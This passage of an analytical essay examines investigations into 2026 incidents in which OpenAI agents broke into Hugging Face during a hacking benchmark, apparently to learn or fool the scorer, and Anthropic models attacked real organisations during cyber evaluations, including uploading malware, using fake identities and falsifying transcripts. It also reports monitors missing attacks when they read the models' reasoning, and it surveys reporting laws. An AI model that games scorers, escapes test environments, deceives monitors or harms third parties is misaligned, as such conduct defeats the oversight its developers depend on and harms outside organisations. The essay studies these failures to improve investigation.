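In its first explanation of the agents' motive, a statement dated 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to ExploitGym and said they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's answers. Its technical report still describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had been instructed that they would fail unless they used a particular flaw in the target software, and they had read in the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would check for this. They sought Hugging Face's data to help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check, so the agents could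 have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The reviewers looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. In 97 cases the agent's reasoning expressed interest in the scorer, and in 89 it expressed interest in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. At least 86 of the 100 must therefore have expressed both:

97 + 89 − 100 = 86

The reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the agents by main motive. It classified about 60% as trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or records. The reviewers say that these two motives are often hard to separate and that they did not have time to check the sorting closely. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

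OpenAI's companion post partly agrees with them. It calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the grader, even though they had found the correct answer days before. Hugging Face had the least evidence about motive because its logs recorded what the agents did but not their reasoning. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be working out what it could do. His description of its behaviour fits either motive.

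Several kinds of evidence could help to settle the question:

- The agents that first looked for Hugging Face credentials on 9 and 10 July may have had different motives from those that joined later. Their transcripts would show more about why the attack began.
- Investigators could check what agents opened first once they were inside. Agents that already had a correct answer but went straight to files about scoring probably weren't looking for solutions.
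- People who had not heard either explanation could sort a random sample of transcripts by hand, and the investigators could then compare their results with Sol's.
- OpenAI could repeat the test in a sealed copy of the environment and tell half the agents, truthfully, that only the answer counts. If those agents stopped trying to get out, the belief about scoring made the difference.

The last would be the strongest evidence, but OpenAI has locked away the research model, and the outside reviewers could not use it. Sol is still available, but it made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI has good reason to be careful about restarting a model that has just broken into another company, so the question may stay open for some time.

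Some of the remedies depend on the agents' motive. If the agents were looking for solutions, benchmark makers should keep solutions well out of agents' reach. If they were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, OpenAI should make its instructions match its scoring. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible makes sense in either case, so OpenAI can do that before the motive is settled.

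### Whether they stopped in the right place

Hugging Face published its disclosure to tell users what had happened and what to do about it, and for that purpose it stopped tracing causes at a sensible point. The company closed the flaws regardless of who the attacker was, much as Railway added its delay for every caller after the PocketOS deletion. Hugging Face could not have traced the incident back to OpenAI's training runs because it did not know OpenAI was involved. The disclosure's main mistake was using the word "root", which suggested that it explained the whole incident.

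The outside reviewers also achieved their aim, which was to understand the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They stated clearly what they had left out. In a summary published the next day under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) repeated that safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not vouch for it.

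There is a good case for an inquiry this narrow. The reviewers had no legal right to any of the evidence, and OpenAI might have refused a broader request. They published 44 days after the attack ended, whereas the Swedish accident authority took 33 months to investigate one hospital death. Other companies would soon have models with similar abilities, so a partial account in August may have been more useful to them than a complete one in 2028. The narrow scope also let the reviewers learn enough to challenge OpenAI's account of the motive.

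But speed does not explain all the exclusions. Interviewing the on-call staff from 27 June need not have taken long, and the reviewers were already in the building. The review did not examine OpenAI's decisions, and OpenAI controlled both the questions and the redactions. Readers who see the words "independent investigation" may assume that somebody independent did examine those decisions.

OpenAI's technical report is the hardest to defend by its own stated purpose, which was to explain why existing safeguards did not prevent the incident. People who can stop a test are a safeguard, and the report records that they let one continue but doesn't explain why. OpenAI had the evidence and could act on the answer, which could change the remedy. New escalation rules will help if staff had no clear rule to follow, but will help much less if they felt under pressure to keep the tests running. Leaving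 the matter to a separate review is reasonable if OpenAI publishes the findings, but otherwise the report has stopped tracing causes just before it reaches management.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report treats a deep problem as mostly ordinary and quotes almost no reasoning from the models or OpenAI's employees. The companion post does quote the models. The lack of employees' reasoning is more serious, because that is the evidence missing about the alert and the restart.

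A month later, journalists reported an earlier possible cause. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times article of 29 September about two employees who had emailed executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. Marcus concludes that OpenAI should replace its management.

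That is a judgment about responsibility, and an investigator would first need to test the causal link by finding out which tests the emails discussed and what protection the employees had asked for. If they wanted OpenAI to monitor agents' reasoning during evaluations, the link is fairly strong, because OpenAI says such monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. The link to release deadlines is weaker, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

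## Tracing a model's behaviour into its training, and reopening a closed finding

OpenAI had restricted access to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so outsiders could not rerun it with different instructions. Anthropic could still run the models from its own incidents that summer, and after rerunning them under altered conditions, it withdrew part of an explanation it had published six weeks earlier.

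### From a misconfigured test to a fault in the model

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents that the company found by searching 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which meant breaking into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. The prompt said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The models broke into real organisations' systems.

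Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's systems but stopped when it identified the company as real.

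Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a test. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, so most of the remedies concerned the test environments.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) revised this account and named two model-level causes. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

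The September report also added a fourth incident, from January. The July search had missed it, and staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times and broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

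The misconfiguration is still a cause, since Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during testing. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given it internet access.

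Anthropic assessed that case in October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company judged the behaviour severe because the model had used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model told the human maintainer of a project there that their warning was unfair. Closing an accidental internet connection would not have prevented any of this.

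### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Most of the September experiments used resampling. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen action, change something in it and let the model continue from there. They do this many times and count how often the model still takes the harmful action. This amounts to a but-for test on a single influence.

If a false belief had driven the PyPI attack, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic added such evidence, including details from security certificates, just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence. The researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, which stopped the model from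 using its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

The model's belief that a target was real therefore affected its behaviour, but doubt about whether it was real had little effect. A model that stops only when it is certain a target is real can do a lot of damage while it is unsure. The other models responded to different changes.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
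|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Fictional company name in place of the real one | Backed off in 0%, compared with 5.5% unchanged |
| Research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Gave up in 100%, within four turns of losing its target |
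| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was real | Acted against it in 67%, compared with 69% unchanged |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner saying that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | Acted against it in 0% |

Opus 4.7 had written that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, so its behaviour changed in response to evidence about permission but not evidence that the company was real. Having no way to abandon the task made a large difference to the research model's behaviour. That is a flaw in the test, and the January incident had a similar one. An investigator who attributed all four incidents to biased reasoning could overlook a simple remedy, which is to give agents a working command for abandoning a task.

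The reruns also undid one of July's more hopeful findings. Anthropic had noted that its most recent model was the one that stopped, and took some encouragement from this. When researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Suppose it had the same independent chance of stopping in every later stretch of ten actions. It would then need this many stretches to have an even chance of having stopped:

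ln(0.5) / ln(1 − 0.055) ≈ 12

That is about 120 more actions against a real company. If whatever kept the model going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which of these two outcomes is closer to the truth.

Resampling has weaknesses. The model continues from a transcript that may already contain much bad behaviour. In the longer reruns, another AI model invents the replies from other computers, and AI graders score the results. Anthropic most trusts comparisons between conditions, because a grader's errors should affect both conditions.

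It also built new simulated exercises that started from scratch. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But in every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. These figures may therefore be weak evidence of how often the models would attack a real system.

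### What a model's written reasoning can prove

Anthropic based its July explanation largely on the text the models wrote while working. Mythos 5 usually described its surroundings as a simulation. In September, the researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate sessions of the same model and asked whether it came from a real system. The answer was yes for 79% of the evidence. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real and 72% as simulated, and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27%.

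The comparison is a little unfair, because the separate sessions had to answer a direct question. Leaving out the 27% makes almost no difference, though:

1.1 / (1.1 + 72) ≈ 1.5%

The model's answers also depended on when and how the researchers asked. They paused the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero when the package went online. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when the question described its answer as a private note the operators would not read (27%, compared with 13%). An investigator who asked only once, late in the run, would have got a very misleading answer.

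Earlier research had given reason for caution. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those models are old now, but Anthropic says its tests of Mythos 5 also show that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

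Written reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat the activity as permitted. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Ignoring the reasoning would also be a mistake, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

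Examining the model's internal activity may not solve the problem. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output contained a sign that the surroundings were real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output can be made up. CHIVE, a project described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, explains odd behaviour by editing prompts and measuring the effect. AI agents with tools for reading internal activity predicted the effects of those edits no better than agents that only read the transcript.

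Reasoning is most useful as a source of explanations to test. Aditya and Gerson, who work on diagnosing models' behaviour, describe a coding agent that puts a bug in the code that monitors it. The agent might be scheming against its developer or just confused, and the two need very different fixes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* observes that researchers who looked into alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. But Anthropic published the benign explanation first, and a closer look then cast doubt on it. Investigators should therefore test a reassuring explanation as hard as an alarming one.

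### Searching the training records

Much of Mythos 5's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. To investigate how the model came to reason in a biased way, Anthropic used AI classifiers to search the records of these attempts for similar behaviour.

They found mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in this training and 2.0% late in it. The most common kind was arguing that a violation didn't matter because the tests would not check for it. Conduct closer to the PyPI incident was much rarer. In about one in 4,000 attempts, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by arguing that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these attempts came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible. In such tasks, the model guessed passwords, reset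 other people's accounts and made up data.

The conduct became rarer as training went on, falling from 0.65% to 0.14% of attempts at related tasks. Conduct that training consistently rewards should become more common, so the decline is evidence against naming the faulty tasks as the cause. Opus 5 had a higher rate late in its training, 0.21%, but behaved better than Mythos 5 in most of the later tests. A count of similar conduct in the records is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do afterwards.

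It would help to know whether attempts with this conduct received higher rewards than other attempts at the same task, because a few faulty tasks can still reward a habit that is becoming rarer overall. The developer should fix any task that rewards it, even if no one can connect that task to the incident. Anthropic says it has since fixed or removed many such tasks.

### Changing the training

A stronger test is to change the training and see how the model changes. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more "alignment environments". These include tasks that nobody can complete legitimately, where the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. An AI grader then scored the model's reasoning for bias in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

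| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Copy with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

The last two versions came from the same midpoint, so the extra tasks probably account for much of the difference between them. This is good evidence for a remedy but weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour, just as lowering a fever with a drug doesn't establish the cause of the fever.

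Anthropic did trace part of the problem to a decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included early forms of a few alignment environments. The second, which Anthropic released, left them out and penalised the model for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its slightly worse results in alignment tests were within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the environments was a mistake that probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

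Few AI companies have published a finding that traces a model's behaviour so far back into their own choices. The experiment only partly supports the finding, because the retrained copy had a broader set of environments than the few Anthropic had left out. The two original versions also differed in their penalty for asking questions. A model that loses reward for asking might learn to carry on when in doubt, much like a reckless one.

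Anthropic could separate the two possible causes by training four copies from the same midpoint, one for each combination of including or leaving out the omitted environments and the penalty. It would need several runs of each because training runs vary, and that could be expensive. The question is still worth pursuing under the combined stop rule, at least on a smaller model, because the answer could change the remedy. If the penalty is responsible, adding more alignment environments would address the behaviour but not its cause.

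Researchers can also deliberately add a suspected cause to a model's training. Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, or earning rewards by exploiting flaws in a task. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this variant attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, never did. Reward hacking in training can therefore produce this kind of attack, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did so in OpenAI's case.

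Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause, and its evidence suggests there may not be one. The company has a remedy that works reasonably well and has identified a decision that plausibly contributed. An investigator should list the penalty for asking questions as unresolved.

### METR's proposal and its inquiry at Anthropic

Everything in the September report comes from the company that trained the models. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

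This kind of inquiry would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to get the basic facts out.

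The table compares the access METR asks for with what Anthropic has publicly said METR will get.

| Access | What it could settle | Anthropic's public description |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | Whether the behaviour recurs when the situation changes | Under discussion in July |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | What the agents did, and in what order | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents |
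| Staff interviews | Why people made the decisions they did | Employees may share confidential information |
| Classifiers run over training data | How often similar conduct occurred in training | Not mentioned |
| Removing training data and retraining | Whether that data made a difference | Not mentioned |

METR treats the last item as an extra for especially thorough investigations. Anthropic calls the access "wide-ranging" and does not present its list as complete, so METR may have more access than the table shows. If METR lacks the last two items, it will have to rely on what Anthropic says about training, where the evidence is hardest to interpret.

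The agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, covers all four incidents. It runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. An extension would explain that, and Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, on terms that varied a good deal. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR was free to disclose this. Readers of the incident report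 should look for a similar statement before deciding how much to rely on its conclusions.

### When to reopen a finding

Anthropic's July report was reasonable for a document finished a week after the search began. Anthropic said it would update the report if details changed, but set no specific conditions for doing so. The problems that later emerged in the report suggest four conditions that any investigator could write down on the day a report is published.

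An investigator should reopen a finding if the harm happens again after the fix. Suppose the filing company restores its confirmation step and the agent then destroys another archive by overwriting the files, which needs no confirmation. The missing step was a real cause, but the investigator now needs to re-examine how the agent identifies copies.

The absence of a repeat proves less than people might expect. The July search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. If a fix had changed nothing, the chance of seeing no such run among the next n would be:

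(1 − 6/141,006)ⁿ

This drops to 5% only when n reaches about 70,000. Four of the six runs were repeats of one test, so the number needed is probably higher. A company that runs a few hundred tests without trouble has learned very little about whether its fix worked.

New access to evidence is another reason to reopen a finding. Anthropic found the January incident because it was gathering records for somebody else. The incident showed that the problem had begun at least three months earlier than the company had reported, and that the command for giving up was broken. If a report lists the evidence its investigators could not get, people will recognise that evidence when it turns up.

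Investigators should also reopen a finding when a prediction based on it fails, so they need to make predictions. For example, "The model attacked because it believed the target was simulated" implies that the model will stop if it sees evidence that the target is real. If Anthropic had written that sentence in July, its own experiment would have contradicted it within weeks. The UK institute's case would have raised the same doubts about any claim that an accidental connection was the whole problem.

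The last condition applies from the start. If a cause rests on one party's word, the investigator should mark it as provisional and say what would confirm it. The cause given in July rested on the model's word, and the one given in September rests partly on Anthropic's, including its statement that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In the company's own simulations of ordinary coding work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment about 60% of the time. Those tasks could not be completed any other way, which may be unusual in practice, and Anthropic's products have safeguards that the tests lacked. Even so, METR's findings would be a good occasion to check Anthropic's statement.

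Reopening an inquiry makes staff who thought the matter was over go through it again, and a company could use endless revisions to avoid ever being held to a conclusion. An inquiry should therefore be reopened only if new information could change a cause or a remedy. The day after the September report came out, Anthropic corrected the time that the package had stayed on PyPI from about 90 minutes to less than an hour. The correction needed only a dated note, which the company added.

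When the stated cause changes, the new report should name the claim it withdraws, as Anthropic's did, and the investigator should tell whoever recorded the old cause. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has an entry dated eight days before the revision, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), that attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments.

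## What reporting laws require a report to say about causes

Anthropic withdrew part of its first explanation 41 days after publishing it. Most AI reporting rules allow 15 days or less, so companies will often have to describe an incident before they understand its causes. The rules differ on whether companies have to give causes at all.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | First deadline | Start date |
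|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026, subject to a proposed delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
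| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Same as California's | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US key practices | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Control incident or near miss | None | October 2026 (voluntary) |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any serious incident to national authorities. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of a medical device. Under the Act, a provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. In the deleted archive case, the filing company would be the provider and the accounting firm the deployer. But an agent that tidies files probably isn't high-risk, so nobody would have to report the loss under this article.

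A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition leaves out near misses.

The word "indirectly" means that a provider can't avoid reporting just because a person made the last decision. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, gives the example of a system that analyses medical data wrongly and a physician who harms a patient by relying on the analysis. The provider has to report this even though the physician chose the treatment.

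The phrase extends the causal chain only forwards, from the system to the harm, and does not specify how far back from the system the provider has to look. A provider could describe the physician's decision in detail, write that the system "misread the scan", and leave out its own choices about training and testing.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 2 days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. The Act gives no percentage for "reasonable likelihood". A threshold below the 66% that Australian transport investigators use makes sense for reporting, though not for a final finding, because a false alarm wastes some of an official's time while a late warning could lead to deaths.

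A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. OpenAI's staff lost evidence this way in July, when they repaired Artifactory by rebuilding it, which erased the agents' messages.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the draft's purposes for reporting include early warning, accountability and timely correction. A provider needs at least a plausible cause before it can correct anything, although an authority can pass on a warning without one. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has issued it. In November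 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a provider should check whether its product is covered yet.

### The code for general-purpose models

Article 55 places a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that these developers must document serious incidents and report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

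Of all these regimes, the code requires the most information about causes. A developer must report the "chain of events" that directly or indirectly led to the incident and provide a root cause analysis. The analysis must cover the model's outputs and whatever contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The developer must also report related patterns, such as data on near misses.

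The code gives developers five days to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. For the other kinds of harm, the deadlines match those in Article 73. Developers update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then file a final report within 60 days.

That timetable suits an investigation much better than a single deadline would. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a five-day report would have been due on 25 July. By then OpenAI had given only its first explanation of the agents' motive, which the outside reviewers disputed a month later. A 15-day report, due on 4 August, would also have come too early to include that correction.

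The code's weakness is that its root cause analysis centres on the model's outputs and has no rule for when to stop tracing causes. OpenAI could use the code's headings to report the impossible tasks and the missing monitoring without explaining why its staff let a test run continue after the alert of 27 June. The Commission would have to ask for that explanation.

The Commission has also published a template for these reports. According to act legal, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though a plaintiff might still find the facts in it useful.

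### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

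California's law requires a developer to report the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to give a cause.

The law did not require anyone to file even that much about the Hugging Face incident. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

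KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons the law did not apply. The attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The lack of injuries or a catastrophe rules out the first three categories, but the exclusion for tests is narrower than KQED suggests. It appears only in the fourth category and applies to tests designed to bring out deception, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, so officials could reasonably have asked whether the incident belonged in the fourth category. They would then have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is hard to judge without knowing why the agents did it. A developer may therefore have to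 investigate causes before it can tell whether it has to report.

Some of the narrowness was deliberate. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. A high threshold keeps officials from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy, and this threshold excluded one of the most informative incidents of the year.

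Other companies would learn little from the reports in any case. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the state publishes only an anonymised annual summary. California may change some of this. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The following month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

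New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version covered incidents linked to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version uses California's definition instead, so an incident like the Hugging Face attack would probably fall below New York's threshold as well.

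### What Washington has asked for

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the Hugging Face attack would qualify. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

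Because the definition includes the word "uninstructed", applying it requires a judgement about causes. If an attacker hides commands in material that an agent reads, as with the Copilot weakness EchoLeak, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident. Separating attacks from an agent's own misconduct is useful for statistics, but an investigator who stopped at the attacker would leave out how the agent handled the commands.

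The retailer's refunds would be hard to classify. Customers lied to the agent, which looks like an attack, but the retailer had told the agent to keep customers happy. An investigator should record both facts, whichever category they choose.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that besides notifying the government, the practices include tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, root cause analysis and an after-action report. Companies should also verify and strengthen containment before restarting their agents. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that somebody had gained administrator access to Artifactory. Investigators can hold companies to these practices from now on, but it would be hindsight to judge OpenAI's July decision to restart by a document from October.

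A federal reporting process may follow. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. But at the end of November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that need further work.

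Whoever designs the reporting process will have to decide whether the deadline runs from the event or from its discovery. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, even though the police had already had the false tip for about two months. A company that rarely searches its logs could discover an event late and still meet such a deadline, so a report should give the dates of both the event and its discovery.

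### Independent investigators and preserved evidence

None of these regimes guarantees that anyone outside the company will examine the causes. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI policy think tank GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but that EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends that the rules cover training, testing and internal use, and specify which data developers must preserve.

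The outside review of the Hugging Face attack is good evidence for the first proposal, because of both what it found and what OpenAI's terms excluded from it. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have had to accept those terms.

Developers can reasonably object that their training records may contain valuable trade secrets. Investigators could read this material on the company's premises and put it in a confidential annex. The public version should then state what kind of information was left out and whether it affected any conclusion.

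Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer observes that a candid account of what engineers knew and when could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Other companies' lawyers may well advise them to publish less than OpenAI did.

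GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. A rule like the one for NTSB reports could protect an AI company's analysis of its own mistakes while still letting courts use its logs. If the protection covered the logs as well, a company could shield damaging evidence by reporting it.

Employees may also tell an outsider less than they would tell a colleague, but an internal investigator may be reluctant to criticise the manager who approved the product. Letting employees speak confidentially, as Anthropic has done for METR's inquiry, would help them be candid.

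Independent investigations are expensive, and a government would struggle to find enough qualified people to run many of them. It should probably reserve them for incidents that caused or could have caused severe harm, especially where the developer holds most of the evidence and made the decisions being investigated.

Preserving evidence is much less burdensome and could apply to far more incidents. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August. If it had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, nobody could have investigated. A rule could start with developers' own test runs, because keeping those transcripts for months raises much weaker privacy concerns than keeping customers' conversations. It should also cover alerts and staff messages, because an agent's transcript won't show why a manager let the agent continue.

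### A report in two stages

Regulators can get both an early warning and a careful account of the causes if they ask for them separately. In aviation, a preliminary report is due within 30 days of an accident and a final one within 12 months if possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks and pricing insurance. An early report can alert people to a new risk, but insurers and engineers need causes that somebody has tested.

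If the filing company had to report the deleted archive, its two reports might contain the following.

| Matter | First report, day 5 | Final report, day 90 |
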